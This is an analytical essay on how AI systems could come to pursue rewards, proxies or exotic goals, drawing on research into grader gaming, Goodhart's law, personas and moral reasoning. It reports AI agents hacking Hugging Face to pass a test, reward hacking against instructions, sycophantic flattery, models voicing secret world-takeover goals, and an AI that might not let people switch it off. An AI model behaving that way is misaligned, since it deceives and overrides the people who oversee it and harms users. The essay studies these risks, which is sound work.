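Suppose graders in training gave a coding model higher marks when it ended its work by confidently stating that it had checked everything. An engineer later tells the model that she ignores these statements and runs the checks herself. If the statement is a habit, the model will keep adding it, even if it agrees that the statement is useless. If the model is trying to impress whoever judges its work, it will drop the statement and look for something else that impresses her.

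A fixed habit of this kind can be annoying and can hide bad work, but it couldn't have produced the attack on Hugging Face. The attackers tried one approach after another, dropped those that failed, and researched what the scorer would check. The experiment that taught copies of o3 opposite beliefs about the grader also points to the pursuit of a goal, because the later checkpoints changed their behaviour to match their beliefs.

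Another test is to vary how long a model thinks. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues reasoned that more thinking should reduce gaming if it is instinctive and models mostly reason in good faith, but increase it if it is deliberate. All six models in this comparison gamed more at high effort than at low effort, but the margins of error overlapped for three of them, and every model gamed less at high effort in at least one setting. The two Claude models gamed at least as often with no reasoning as with a lot of it. The gaming looks like a mixture of habit and deliberate pursuit, in proportions that depend on the model and the task.

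Researchers disagree about how far models pursue scores outside tests. One view is that they do so flexibly mainly when a task looks like a graded exercise, with a definite goal, a likely scoring rule and nobody to talk to. The main argument for this view is that models are useful. If an engineer asked which of two database designs would be easier to maintain, a model that chased a score in every situation would waste time looking for an answer key that doesn't exist, and few people would pay to use it. On this view, the faults people notice in ordinary use are mostly habits, since they persist even when a user makes clear they are unwelcome.

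One reply is that models do sometimes game ordinary coding work, especially on long and difficult jobs. Someone who checks a model's work every few minutes will see less of this than someone who leaves it running overnight, so gaming may depend on how long a model works without supervision rather than on whether the task looks like a test. Models could also cheat as a last resort when honest work has failed.

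A second reply is that good behaviour in conversation could be a way of pursuing reward. Developers can also grade conversations, using detailed marking guides that are harder to exploit than a set of tests. If doing what the user wants is the easiest way to score well, a reward-seeking model will be helpful. It will behave differently in a hacking test because it expects a different grader there.

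Having habits and pursuing a score may also not be sharply distinct. A model could have thousands of small habits, each responding to a different feature of the situation. If they covered enough cases, the model would adapt much like one that pursues a score, at least until it met a case that none of them covered.

Kokotajlo distinguishes a model that wants to be reinforced from one that wants to do whatever training would have reinforced, whether or not anyone is still grading it. The second kind could game a task for a real customer while knowing that no reward will follow. So gaming in ordinary use doesn't show that a model has mistaken the job for a test.

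Researchers could compare some of these explanations by giving a model the same coding job in four versions, presented either as a conversation or as a graded exercise, and lasting either ten minutes with supervision or ten hours without it. If appearance matters most, the model should game the short graded exercise more than the long conversation. If supervision matters most, it should game the long conversation more. The Hugging Face incident doesn't separate these explanations, because the agents were taking a test, running for days without supervision, and in many cases facing tasks that were impossible to do honestly.

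### Two ways to mix goals

A model could be helpful in one situation and chase a score in another because it has more than one goal. Kokotajlo describes two kinds of mixture. In a weighted compromise, an AI cares about two goals at once and trades them off. In an if-else compromise, it pursues one goal under some conditions and another the rest of the time.

For example, a coding model might have to choose between two patches, each scored from 0 to 1 on how well it works and how well it does on the tests. Patch A scores 0.9 for working well and 0.6 on the tests, while patch B scores 0.5 and 1. A model that gives 70% of the weight to working software values A at 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.81 and B at 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.65, so it chooses A. If the weight on working software fell below 50%, it would choose B. An if-else model might choose A whenever it is working with a person and B whenever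 the task looks like a graded exercise, however much better A works.

We can distinguish an agent that weighs its goals against each other from one that switches between them by looking at what it does when it could serve one goal with little sacrifice. Kokotajlo compares AIs to companies. A company that weighed disaster relief against profit would donate some of its profits to relief around the world. Another company might pursue only profit until a disaster struck nearby, and then help. In ordinary times it would give nothing, even if a donation would do a lot of good and cost it very little.

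The same test could work on a coding model. Researchers could set a graded exercise in which one extra line would make the program much more reliable without affecting its score. A model with a weighted mixture would add the line, while an if-else model that had switched to pursuing the score would have no reason to add it.

In another of Kokotajlo's examples, an AI thinks of itself as following its developers' written rules but has persuaded itself that the best way to do so is usually to get reinforced. It pursues reinforcement in 95% of situations, but in the other 5%, where the rules clearly require or forbid something, it obeys them even if that means less reward. Some of the restraint on the message board looks similar. For example, agents that were using a hacked machine refused to send a stranger a polite email. But an agent that weighed ethics against passing could also have refused,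 if it thought the email was wrong enough or unlikely enough to help.

If-else mixtures make testing less informative. A developer who sees a model behave well in thousands of conversations learns about the goal it pursues in conversations, but may learn very little about the goal it pursues when working alone on a scored task. The developer also may not know what makes the model switch between goals.

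A model's goals may also be unsettled in situations unlike any it has encountered. Kokotajlo points out that two friends with much the same values can disagree strongly about runaway trolleys or strange utopias in a philosophy class. Their answers may depend on how the teacher words the question or which film they saw the night before. An AI might likewise pursue consistent goals in familiar situations and act skilfully but unpredictably in very strange ones.

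Exotic goals could arise this way without having to survive training. An AI with ordinary proxies could reach an odd conclusion about what they imply in a new situation and act on it. But this route doesn't lead to hedonium in particular, and a goal that depends on wording or chance might change again before the AI could carry out a long plan for it.

### What three forecasters expected

The April 2025 forecast by Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland also covered written rules, reward, other goals and mixtures. The table gives each forecaster's probability that a given kind of goal will feature prominently in the behaviour of Agent-3, their fictional AI research engineer.

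| Kind of goal | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals in the developers' written rules | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| Reward or reinforcement | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Proxies, including means that have become ends | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Other goals | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| An if-else mixture | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| A weighted mixture | 40% | 90% | 80% |

Adding their figures for intended goals and for distorted versions of the intended or written goals to the first four rows gives totals of 260% for Kokotajlo and 250% for each of the others. The totals exceed 100% because Agent-3 could have several of these kinds of goal at once. Each forecaster therefore expected an average of about two and a half kinds to feature prominently. An AI driven by a single goal, like the paperclip maximizer, was not the typical outcome they expected.

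The "other" row covers every goal that the forecasters didn't list separately, including goals absorbed from stories about AI, moral views that an AI reaches by reasoning (such as a demanding theory of justice), and very simple goals. Larsen's 90% for this row therefore doesn't mean he thought Agent-3 would probably want paperclips or hedonium. Kokotajlo notes that the vast majority of possible goals fall under "other", but that for most specific ones it is hard to tell a plausible story about how an AI would come to have them. None of the three forecasters gave a separate probability for exotic goals, but it can't be higher than the one they gave for the whole category.

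Apart from mixtures, the largest disagreement is about reward, to which Kokotajlo gave 50% and Larsen 5%. The case for a high figure is Cotra's argument that training weakens any aim that reduces reward. Kokotajlo also lists reasons for a lower figure. Training has a finite number of steps, and conflicts between reward and the model's other aims may be too rare to matter. Developers could also detect a model whose only goal is reward by setting traps in which an AI earns reward by plainly breaking the rules.

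All three made their guesses before researchers published the o3 measurements and before the attack on Hugging Face. The measurements and the attack both make 5% look too low for models like today's, at least during tests. But Agent-3 is a different and more capable system, and a model can pursue reward intensely in graded exercises without that pursuit being prominent in its other behavior.

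## How an ordinary proxy can lead to an extreme outcome

A system can produce a strange outcome without having an exotic goal. If it pursues an ordinary proxy without limit and gains new ways of pursuing it, the result may look as odd as a galaxy full of paperclips.

Suppose the developers of a chat assistant ask users after each conversation how happy they are, on a scale from 0 to 10, and use the answers as the reward. The assistant learns to want users to report being happy. What it does about this depends on what it is able to do:

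1. If it can only write simple messages, its best option is to be useful, kind and funny, which is what the developers wanted.
2. Once it can predict people's reactions well, it finds that flattery also raises the score.
3. If it can choose whom to survey, it can avoid asking users who seem upset.
4. If it controls medicine and people's surroundings, it can keep everyone on a drug that makes them answer 10.
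5. If it can build new minds, it can make users who are always delighted and cost far less to please than human beings.

The goal stays the same throughout, and only the assistant's options change. A publicly released model has already shown the flattery. Lambert's *Lecture 9*, part of a course on training language models, describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model approve of nearly anything. When a user claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet", the model called this "incredibly powerful". OpenAI withdrew the update after three days, although its training metrics had looked healthy. The last two steps are speculation about much more capable systems.

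Whether the last step produces hedonium depends on what exactly the assistant learned to want. The survey scores leave several possibilities open:

| What the assistant wants | What it would do with nearly unlimited means |
|---|---|
| An average score of 10 from this week's users | get every current user to answer 10, then stop |
| As many scores of 10 as possible | build machines that submit scores of 10, with nobody feeling anything |
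| As much pleasure as possible for people alive today | keep everyone alive and permanently drugged |
| As much pleasure as possible, whoever feels it | fill space with hedonium |

All four assistants would behave almost identically as long as they could only write helpful messages. Only the fourth would make hedonium, and the reward doesn't particularly favour its goal, because the developers scored what users reported rather than what they felt. The first assistant's goal is also a proxy, but that assistant would eventually have nothing left to do.

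### What happens to everything the proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a mathematical model of why pursuing a proxy can do so much damage. It describes the state of the world with L numbers, each measuring an attribute that people value, such as health or free time. More of each attribute is better, but they all draw on shared resources, so beyond some point people can't have more of one without giving up some of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

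People give a robot a proxy that counts only some of these attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as it can go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible level. Suppose free time is missing from the proxy and is still above that level. The robot could cut free time slightly and use the resources this releases to increase an attribute the proxy counts. That would raise the proxy, so the world can't have reached its final state yet.

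Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of these four attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best arrangement sets each attribute to 5, for a total of 20. Suppose the designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy, because the others are harder to measure, and no attribute can fall below zero. The system ends up with about 7.1 for each of those two and zero for diversity and well-being, a total of about 14.1. In the paper's plot of this example, the true value rises, levels off and then falls quickly.

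Language models show a mild version of this. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) optimized models to win sales, votes or attention on social media. The models got modestly better at winning, but deception and disinformation increased disproportionately, even when the models were explicitly told to stay truthful. In one case, a news article reported at least 78 deaths and the model's post raised the number to 80. Truthfulness, which the score left out, declined but stayed far above its minimum.

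An attribute at its floor isn't necessarily a disaster, since the floor may be tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore ask when optimizing the proxy is certain to push the true value below any level we care to name. They require two conditions:

- If the world changes far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or worse than the chosen level. Mathematicians call this property compactness. It holds, for example, if extra revenue brings less and less benefit for its cost, so that it can't make up for an endless decline in well-being.
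- At least one attribute missing from the proxy has a low enough floor.

When both conditions hold, the loss doesn't depend on the robot's search method. A cleverer one would reach the same bad state.

### How bad does it have to get?

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophy article, argues that compactness is the wrong condition. He uses a world with two valuable things, happiness (x) and beauty (y). The true value is x + y, neither can fall below zero, and resources limit them so that

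2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20.

Each further unit of happiness or beauty therefore uses twice as much as the one before. The best state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. A robot that maximizes happiness alone drives beauty to zero and raises happiness to about 4.25.

If the world started with 3 of each, the robot has lowered the total from 6 to 4.25. But if the world started with 2 of each, the total has risen from 4 to 4.25, and people are better off. Compactness holds in both cases, so we can't use it alone to predict whether the robot will make things worse.

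It is also too strong, because it rules out every measure of value with a limit on how bad things can get. Neth shows that the robot can go wrong in the same way under such a measure.

He proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds if every best possible state has at least one omitted attribute above its floor. Maximizing the proxy then can't produce the best outcome, though the result may still be better than today. Actual Balance holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor today, and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today. Maximizing the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than if the robot had done nothing. The world that started with 3 of each meets Actual Balance, but the one that started with 2 of each doesn't.

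Actual Balance seems very plausible for a system that maximizes pleasure. The attributes such a system ignores include freedom, knowledge and people staying alive, and few of us would trade the present world for one with as little of these as possible, however pleasant it was. Someone who values only pleasure would disagree, because the system's goal leaves out nothing they value, and would consider hedonium the best outcome.

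These results describe the long run, and neither Neth nor Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can say how soon things would turn bad. The results also depend on the assumption that the proxy always goes up when the attributes it counts go up. If the robot is instead satisfied with a certain amount of happiness, it gains nothing by cutting beauty to get more, and the proof that beauty falls to its floor no longer works.

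### An example with ten units

An invented example shows how much a limit can matter. People have ten units of resources to divide between pleasure, x, and everything else they value, y. The true value is √x + √y, so each further unit of either adds less than the one before. An AI that cares only about pleasure decides how much goes to x, and the rest goes to y.

| Units for pleasure | Units for everything else | True value |
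|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 6 | 4 | 4.45 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

The best division is an even split, which gives people a value of 4.47. An AI that maximizes pleasure puts all ten units into it and leaves people with 3.16. An AI that stops once pleasure reaches 6 leaves them with 4.45, nearly the best possible. Both AIs are wrong about what matters in the same way, since neither gives any weight to y. Most of the loss comes from the tenth unit. Moving from 5 units of pleasure to 9 lowers the value by 0.47, and moving from 9 to 10 lowers it by another 0.84.

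With the sum of square roots, pleasure can partly make up for losing everything else. If the true value were instead √x × √y, the even split would be worth 5, stopping at 6 would be worth about 4.9, and maximizing pleasure would be worth nothing. The limit matters more when it is harder to make up for what the proxy leaves out.

Developers who worry about a proxy usually try to improve what it measures, for example by adding well-being to the list of things the recommendation system counts. This helps, but an open-ended proxy is still dangerous if the list misses anything important. If the proxy has a limit, beyond which more no longer counts as better, the result may be acceptable even when the list is badly incomplete.

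A limit has to cover everything that could grow, though. An assistant that wants each user to be at 10 wouldn't try to raise anyone to 11, but it could still want more users. One that wants a fixed number of happy users might want them to stay happy for as long as possible, or it might keep gathering resources to become more certain of its count, like Bostrom's machine that wants 32 paperclips.

People can also set a limit from outside. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the robot does no harm if it leaves everything the proxy omits as it was. They also show that people can keep improving the world by regularly replacing the proxy with one that counts the attributes that matter most at that point. This requires that the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react.

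Neth objects that people use proxies because some things are hard to measure, and that these remedies require measuring them. He suggests "chill optimization" instead, in which people stop the system when things start getting worse and then look for a better proxy. If the ten-unit world began with one unit for pleasure, its value would rise from 4 to 4.47 at the even split and then fall, so people would stop the AI soon after that. This works only if they notice the decline in time and the AI lets them switch it off.

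### Why a harder search can find worse plans

An AI with more options is more likely to find one that scores well on the proxy without achieving the true goal. Suppose our assistant compares a million plans for increasing the number of users who report being happy. Most of the plans would help users a little, and the survey would measure the effect roughly correctly. But one plan would corrupt the survey software and record a billion happy answers. An assistant that picks the plan with the highest number would pick this one. With only ten plans to choose from, it would probably have picked something useful.

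According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the strength of this effect depends on the discrepancy between the measure and the true goal, especially on how often that discrepancy is extreme. In the weak form of the law, pushing the measure further becomes useless for the goal. In the strong form, it does harm. The strong form is more likely when the discrepancy has a heavy tail, meaning that enormous values are rare but not vanishingly rare. The corrupted survey produces a discrepancy of this kind.

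Goodhart's law also has a benign form, in which pushing the measure further keeps helping. This can happen when excellent plans are more common than extremely overrated ones. The outcome also depends on how the discrepancy between the measure and the true goal relates to the true goal itself. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) analyses a case in which large discrepancies tend to occur where the true goal is low, as they would if the plans that distort the survey most were also the worst for users. Harder optimization then drives the true goal towards zero, and does so faster if extreme discrepancies are rarer. We might expect the opposite if we considered only how rare those discrepancies are.

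Capping the score helps here too. If the assistant gains nothing from more than a thousand happy answers, the plan that records a billion scores no higher than an honest plan that reaches a thousand. The assistant might still choose the corrupt plan if it were easier.

### How many small drives could become one principle

The proxies an AI learns in training may start out small and tied to particular situations. A chat assistant might have separate drives to cheer up sad users, earn thanks, avoid offending people and suggest ways to relieve pain. None of these drives is a goal for the whole universe, so some further process would have to turn them into one.

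In *Value systematization*, Ngo (2023) suggests this could happen through a process of the same name, in which an agent comes to represent its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Physicists did something similar with their beliefs when they came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity.

His clearest human example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as other people, but some of them come to care mainly about maximizing welfare, which explains many of those intuitions at once. A person who used to value honesty for its own sake may decide that it matters only because it usually makes people better off, and start lying when a lie would do more good. In the same way, the chat assistant could recast its four drives as "more pleasure and less pain", and then have no reason to limit that goal to its users.

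Ngo suggests that in advanced AI systems, curiosity, a liking for new tools and a habit of stockpiling resources might become a desire for power over the world. Drives to form emotional connections and to appear trustworthy might become a desire for influence over people. But the process can also turn out well, as when human morality and a habit of cooperating with other AIs become benevolence towards all agents.

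Training itself could cause this change, because it tends to favour simple solutions. A model could also reason about a conflict between two of its drives, and training would then reinforce the answer it reached. The change may not happen until the model is in a new situation. Ngo compares this to a politician who promises to govern well but thinks seriously about what to do with power only after winning the election. Tests run before the change would correctly show that the model had acceptable values.

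### Would a model simplify its values that far?

An agent that systematizes its values gives up things it used to care about. Ngo calls the reluctance to do so conservatism, and describes systematization as a trade-off between conservatism and simplicity. Most people don't systematize their values all the way to utilitarianism, and hardly anyone feels a need to derive their taste in food from a single principle. Ngo expects early advanced AIs to be, if anything, more conservative than people. Human brains have less data and less capacity, so they have more reason to simplify.

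He is therefore sceptical that a model would end up maximizing molecular squiggles. Earlier versions of the model would find that goal alien and resist the change. Squiggles are also not clearly the simplest thing to want, because how simple a value is depends on the concepts the agent already has. A superintelligence would still have large-scale concepts such as intelligence and power, and it could use them to build a simple goal much closer to its original values.

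By this reasoning, hedonium is a more likely outcome than squiggles, at least for a model rewarded in training for pleasing people. Pleasure is a familiar concept in language models' training text, and it is closely related to what the users approved of. But "maximizing human flourishing" may be almost as simple a goal, and a model that chose it would give up less of what it already values. The chat assistant would prefer hedonium only if it cared a great deal about simplicity and very little about its other values.

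A commenter on Ngo's post doubts that a model would replace its values. If an agent wants three things for their own sake and notices that one principle roughly covers them, it can use the principle as a shortcut when planning and still check the results against the three things. It would replace them with the principle only if it also had a very strong desire to simplify. Ngo replies that narrow values are often too vague to settle a conflict, as when someone's rules against killing permit pulling a lever to divert a trolley but forbid pushing a man in front of it. Replacing the rules with a principle would settle such cases.

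Ngo's reply gives a reason to revise vague values, but revising them doesn't require reducing them to a single principle. Another commenter points out that a person can settle a conflict between rules by adding an exception to one of them, and that chess experts often develop more detailed rules with more exceptions as they improve. A model with billions of weights has the capacity to store many exceptions.

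Values can also become narrower, which Ngo calls value concretization. He imagines a model that wants resources in general and is then trained in settings where money is the only resource. Wanting money earns just as much reward there, so the model may lose the broader desire. Ngo acknowledges that value systematization is very speculative.

### Where the path to an extreme outcome could break

An ordinary proxy would lead to something like hedonium only if three conditions held, and any of them could fail. The proxy would have to be open-ended and extend beyond the situations the model trained in, and the model would have to pursue it very hard with powerful means.

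Many learned proxies have a natural limit. A coding model whose goal is to pass the tests can't do better than passing all of them. But a limited goal can still cause trouble if it is hard to reach, as it was for the agents that attacked Hugging Face while trying to pass a single test.

Even if most of a model's proxies have limits, one that doesn't could come to dominate. Suppose an assistant needs two units of resources for each of three limited goals and spends whatever is left on a weak, open-ended curiosity. It spends 40% of its resources on curiosity when it has ten units, and 99.9994% when it has a million. Curiosity looked like a minor trait while resources were scarce, so the developers might have seen no reason to train it away. But if one of the limited goals is a firm rule against taking what belongs to other people, the assistant never gets the million units.

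Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* raises a similar issue for developers who consider giving a model what it wants. Once an easily satisfied desire is met, the model is free to concentrate on its other aims. This means helping the developers if that desire is the main way the model differs from what they intended, but it could mean taking power from them if the model also wants to do that.

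A proxy may also apply only for a short time or in one kind of setting. An assistant that wants its user to be happy when the conversation ends has no use for factories that will take ten years to build. It might harm the user by manipulating them, but it has little reason to look beyond the conversation. It is uncertain how far a proxy learned in short episodes would extend beyond them, and whether systematization would remove such limits.

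Finally, no real system optimizes perfectly. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) gives three reasons why a trained model never fully satisfies the objective its developers set. A network of limited size can't represent the ideal solution exactly, training covers only a sample of the situations the model will meet, and training stops before it finds the best possible weights.

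An imperfect maximizer does less damage than a perfect one. In the ten-unit example, an AI that raised pleasure only to 9 would leave people with 4.00 instead of 3.16. But Maier and colleagues still see imprecise training as a reason for concern, because if training doesn't instil the objective exactly, developers can't be sure that it instils any safeguard they add to the objective either. They also argue that nobody can work out in advance how much optimization is too much, since that would require an exact description of what people want. They call the harmful form of Goodhart's law a plausible default for general-purpose AI, and recommend a firm limit on optimization, for example by stopping training early.

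Maier and colleagues make a reasonable case for caution, but we can't judge how likely a system is to reach the danger just from not knowing where it begins. Their mathematical results hold for particular families of probability distributions, and nobody knows which of these, if any, describes a large language model. They are also mainly concerned with how hard developers optimize the model, whereas whether a goal of making users happy leads to hedonium depends on how hard the model optimizes the world. Intense training could produce a model that does its job extremely well through many limited habits and has no reason to seek resources on the scale of a galaxy.

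## Goals taken from text, moral reasoning or deliberate design

A chat assistant that learned to please its users could end up making hedonium if it pursued that proxy to an extreme. But a system might also come to want hedonium even if nothing like it was ever correlated with high scores in training. Language models are trained on text about strange goals before anyone grades their outputs, and they might pick up the goal there. A system that reasoned carefully about ethics might conclude that only pleasure matters, and a person who already believes this might deliberately build a system with that goal.

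### Characters learned from text

To predict text well, a network has to predict what the people in the text will do. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the example of a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. A model that continues the story sensibly has to keep track of what each of them knows and wants. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, call such learned characters personas. A model can simulate many personas, based on real people, fictional characters, and real and fictional AI systems.

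On this account, the later stages of training mostly select and refine one character, the Assistant, rather than build a new agent. The Assistant then answers users. Each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like, so training moves the model towards the sort of character who would have given the answer in that example.

In the strictest version of this idea, training works like updating probabilities. In this invented example, a model learns from one piece of code containing a security hole that nobody asked for:

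| Character | Share before | Chance of writing such code | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful programmer | 90% | 1% | 25% |
| Careless programmer | 9% | 20% | 50% |
| Malicious programmer | 1% | 90% | 25% |

The malicious character's share grows from 1% to 25%, because that character was by far the most likely to write the code. Marks and colleagues think the strict version is somewhat too strong, but it helps explain some odd results. When Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, its outputs began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. A model trained to use archaic bird names later gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct for part of the nineteenth century.

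The wider effect disappears if the user in the training examples explicitly asks for insecure code. Any of the three programmers might write it on request, so the code is then only weak evidence about which of them the Assistant is.

The persona account also explains why a real model has claimed to want paperclips. Anthropic's researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, about being careful not to reveal its secret goal, and the model continued with "making paperclips". It then gave the user an ordinary, harmless answer. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that any of Claude's later training would have encouraged this goal. They think the network filled in a typical secret goal for a fictional AI.

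This shows which goal the model associates with secretive AIs, but the researchers had already established in their opening words that there was a secret. The model would probably have supplied a typical secret goal whatever its own goals were. However, Marks and colleagues also note that assistants early in post-training sometimes say they want to take over the world to make paperclips.

Bostrom picked paperclips because they were arbitrary, but they no longer are for a model trained on text, because so many people have retold the story that the model is much more likely to come up with paperclips than staples. Philosophers and forum users have written about hedonium too, though probably much less often, so a model is also more likely to come up with hedonium than with most equally strange goals.

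Training may not favor a character that secretly wants hedonium, even if the model can already play it. If that character starts out a million times less common than a helpful programmer and writes equally good code, rewarding good code won't change the ratio. It could become more common if training rewarded something it does better, such as always answering moral dilemmas by adding up pleasure.

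### Stories about cheating, and cheating itself

A model can acquire a trait from text that only describes the trait. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its training included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

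In 2025, Anthropic found something similar with reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a fault in the task or its grading. Models sometimes tried to get reward even when instructed not to, and whether they did depended partly on whether they had read documents claiming that AI models tend to reward hack. Kokotajlo describes the result as preliminary but thinks it supports the idea that models are playing the role of an AI as they understand it. If so, future systems could take their goals straight from science fiction, unless later reinforcement learning overrides them.

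Cheating can also change how a model behaves elsewhere. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes an experiment in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. Researchers told Claude not to reward hack but trained it on tasks where it could. Claude cheated, and by Amodei's account it decided that it must be a "bad person" and took up other destructive behaviours. The researchers solved the problem by telling Claude to reward hack whenever it got the chance and explaining that this would help them understand the tasks. Claude could then cheat and still regard itself as good.

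Amodei stresses that this experiment used Anthropic's real production training tasks. That makes it more worrying than the insecure code experiment, where researchers chose the training data to see what would happen. The result also means that a proxy and a persona can't always be separated, because training rewarded the cheating directly, and the character that came with it had other behaviours that training had never rewarded.

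The goals and traits that emerged in these experiments, such as malice, cheating and world domination, are familiar from human life and fiction. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour more generally to come from traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment rather than from unpredictable alien drives. If they are right, a model could well become dangerous, but its motives would probably be ones that people often write about.

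Developers can also benefit from the effect. Tice and colleagues found that adding descriptions of badly behaved AI to a model's early training text made the finished assistant behave worse, and adding descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better. Anthropic wrote a document called Claude's constitution partly to give the model a good character to adopt.

### What more reinforcement learning would change

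The strongest objection to relying on personas is that they may matter less in future systems. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that today's language models are fairly nice because they get most of their abilities by imitating text. When the next letter in the text is "a", the model learns to output "a". Turning observation directly into behaviour in this way also gives the model humanlike habits and desires.

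He illustrates this with rough guesses about a difficult mathematical proof. A network with random weights might have a 1 in 10⁵⁰ chance of producing the proof. The chance might rise to 0.1% after training on text, 1% after training on people's or AIs' ratings, and 30% after reinforcement learning on checkable problems. By these guesses, training on text multiplies the chance by 10⁴⁷, and all later training multiplies it by only 300.

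Byrnes then sorts a model's behaviour into three kinds: nice behaviour that stays nice, nice behaviour that hides a plan to betray people, and behaviour that is grumpy or incoherent. Training on text produces far more of the first kind than the second, because people who are nice in writing mostly aren't plotting anything. Training on ratings removes the third kind but leaves the ratio of the first two unchanged, because raters can't tell them apart. Reinforcement learning on hard tasks selects for success by any means, so he expects it to increase the share of the second kind. He presents this as an oversimplified sketch and has no measurements of the shares.

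He worries most about systems that would learn like a brain, without imitating text. Seeing Ahmed queue for ice cream would teach such a system what Ahmed wants and what queueing achieves, but it would not make the system want to queue. Its desires would come from its reward function, the rule that assigns reward. He expects the system to treat people as objects to manipulate unless someone works out how to write kindness into that rule.

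Marks and colleagues agree that much more reinforcement learning could produce goals that belong to no persona. They consider a range of views about the network that produces the Assistant. At one extreme, the network is an alien creature that only plays the Assistant and might one day stop. At the other, it has no aims of its own and is more like an operating system on which the Assistant runs. In an intermediate view, a model rewarded for keeping users engaged might learn to switch between characters until one holds the user's attention, even if none of the characters cares about engagement.

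Reinforcement learning grew substantially during 2025, and Marks and colleagues say they had not found the persona account becoming less useful, though this is an impression they did not measure. The growth of o3's reasoning about its graders suggests that reinforcement learning can already strengthen tendencies that developers didn't ask for, although a persona might have those tendencies too.

Byrnes's objection makes the future look more dangerous, but it doesn't make hedonium more likely. If imitation matters less, so do the stories and philosophical essays from which a model might have picked up the idea. The model's goals would depend more on reward, and therefore on which proxies training selects.

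### From moral truth to hedonium

A system could also reach the idea by reasoning. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. There are objective moral truths.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent system can discover them.
3. Any such system that knows them will act on them.
4. The true morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, on which the best outcome is the one with the greatest surplus of pleasure over suffering.
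5. Hedonium produces far more pleasure from the same matter than human beings do.

If all five premises hold, a superintelligence would turn as much matter as it could, including us, into hedonium. The system's original goal wouldn't matter, because even a paperclip maximizer would recognize the moral truth and change its goal. Häggström traces the scenario to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). He calls the first three premises the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and notes that philosophers strongly dispute each of them.

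Bostrom suggested a compromise: let the accessible universe become hedonium except for a small preserve, perhaps the Milky Way, where humans and other animals could flourish for billions of years. This would still leave about a hundred billion galaxies for pleasure. To someone who thinks hedonistic utilitarianism might be true, giving up one galaxy in a hundred billion seems a very small sacrifice to avoid killing everyone.

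But a system that fitted all five premises would not leave the Milky Way as a preserve, because converting it to hedonium would also create more pleasure. Häggström discusses this compromise for a different case, in which hedonistic utilitarianism is true but machines are not compelled to follow it, so people can choose the machines' values. The preserve is therefore an option only if the Tall Order fails.

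Premise 3 looks weakest. Häggström imagines a superintelligence that wants only to win games of Go and has worked out that killing everyone would help. It could correctly conclude that this would break the Ten Commandments, or reduce the world's pleasure minus its suffering, and would likely react with "Yes, but so what". Even if moral facts are as objective as facts about the tides, a machine could know all of them without caring about them.

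People often fail to act on their moral beliefs too. Someone may sincerely think it is wrong to eat meat and order a steak anyway. The belief may still give them some reluctance, but premise 3 requires moral knowledge to outweigh every other motive in every mind that is clever enough, however its builders made it.

Häggström can't rule this out, and he admits that his defence of the paperclip maximizer is slightly circular. He had argued that a machine that abandoned paperclips for a worthier goal couldn't really have had paperclips as its final goal. In doing so, he assumed that a clever machine can have a stable final goal of this kind, which contradicts premise 3. He also reports a suggestion by the researcher Stuart Armstrong that the truth may lie in between, with reflection leading machines to one of several possible goals, depending on where they started.

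Premise 4 is also uncertain, because a machine that discovered and obeyed moral truth might find that killing people is wrong however much pleasure it produces. Suppose each of the first four premises has a 50% chance of being true if the earlier ones are, and the fifth has a 90% chance. The probability that all five are true is then about 6%. If we lower premise 3 to 10%, it drops to about 1%. These figures are invented, but they show how quickly the probability falls when an argument has five disputed steps.

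Another version of the moral route needs none of the first three premises. Suppose developers train a model to care about doing what is right, and the model becomes convinced that only pleasure matters. Training has already given the model a motive to act on its moral beliefs, so it would pursue pleasure even if this belief were mistaken or there were no moral truths. Amodei gives an example of this kind, in which an AI decides that exterminating humanity is justified because people eat animals. Kokotajlo compares this route to people studying philosophy and adopting grand ideologies.

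This version seems more plausible than the first, since developers try to give models moral values. The weak point is now the step from accepting a theory to letting it override everything else. A model trained to be ethical also learns to keep promises, respect people's choices and avoid killing anyone, so it could take a theory's recommendation to kill everyone as proof that the theory is wrong, as many philosophy students do. Value systematization could weaken this resistance, but only in a model that cared a great deal about having simple values.

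### Someone could build it

A person who wanted hedonium could also deliberately try to give a system that goal. Because the developers would have intended it, the goal would not be exotic in the sense used so far, but the result would be just as bad for everyone else.

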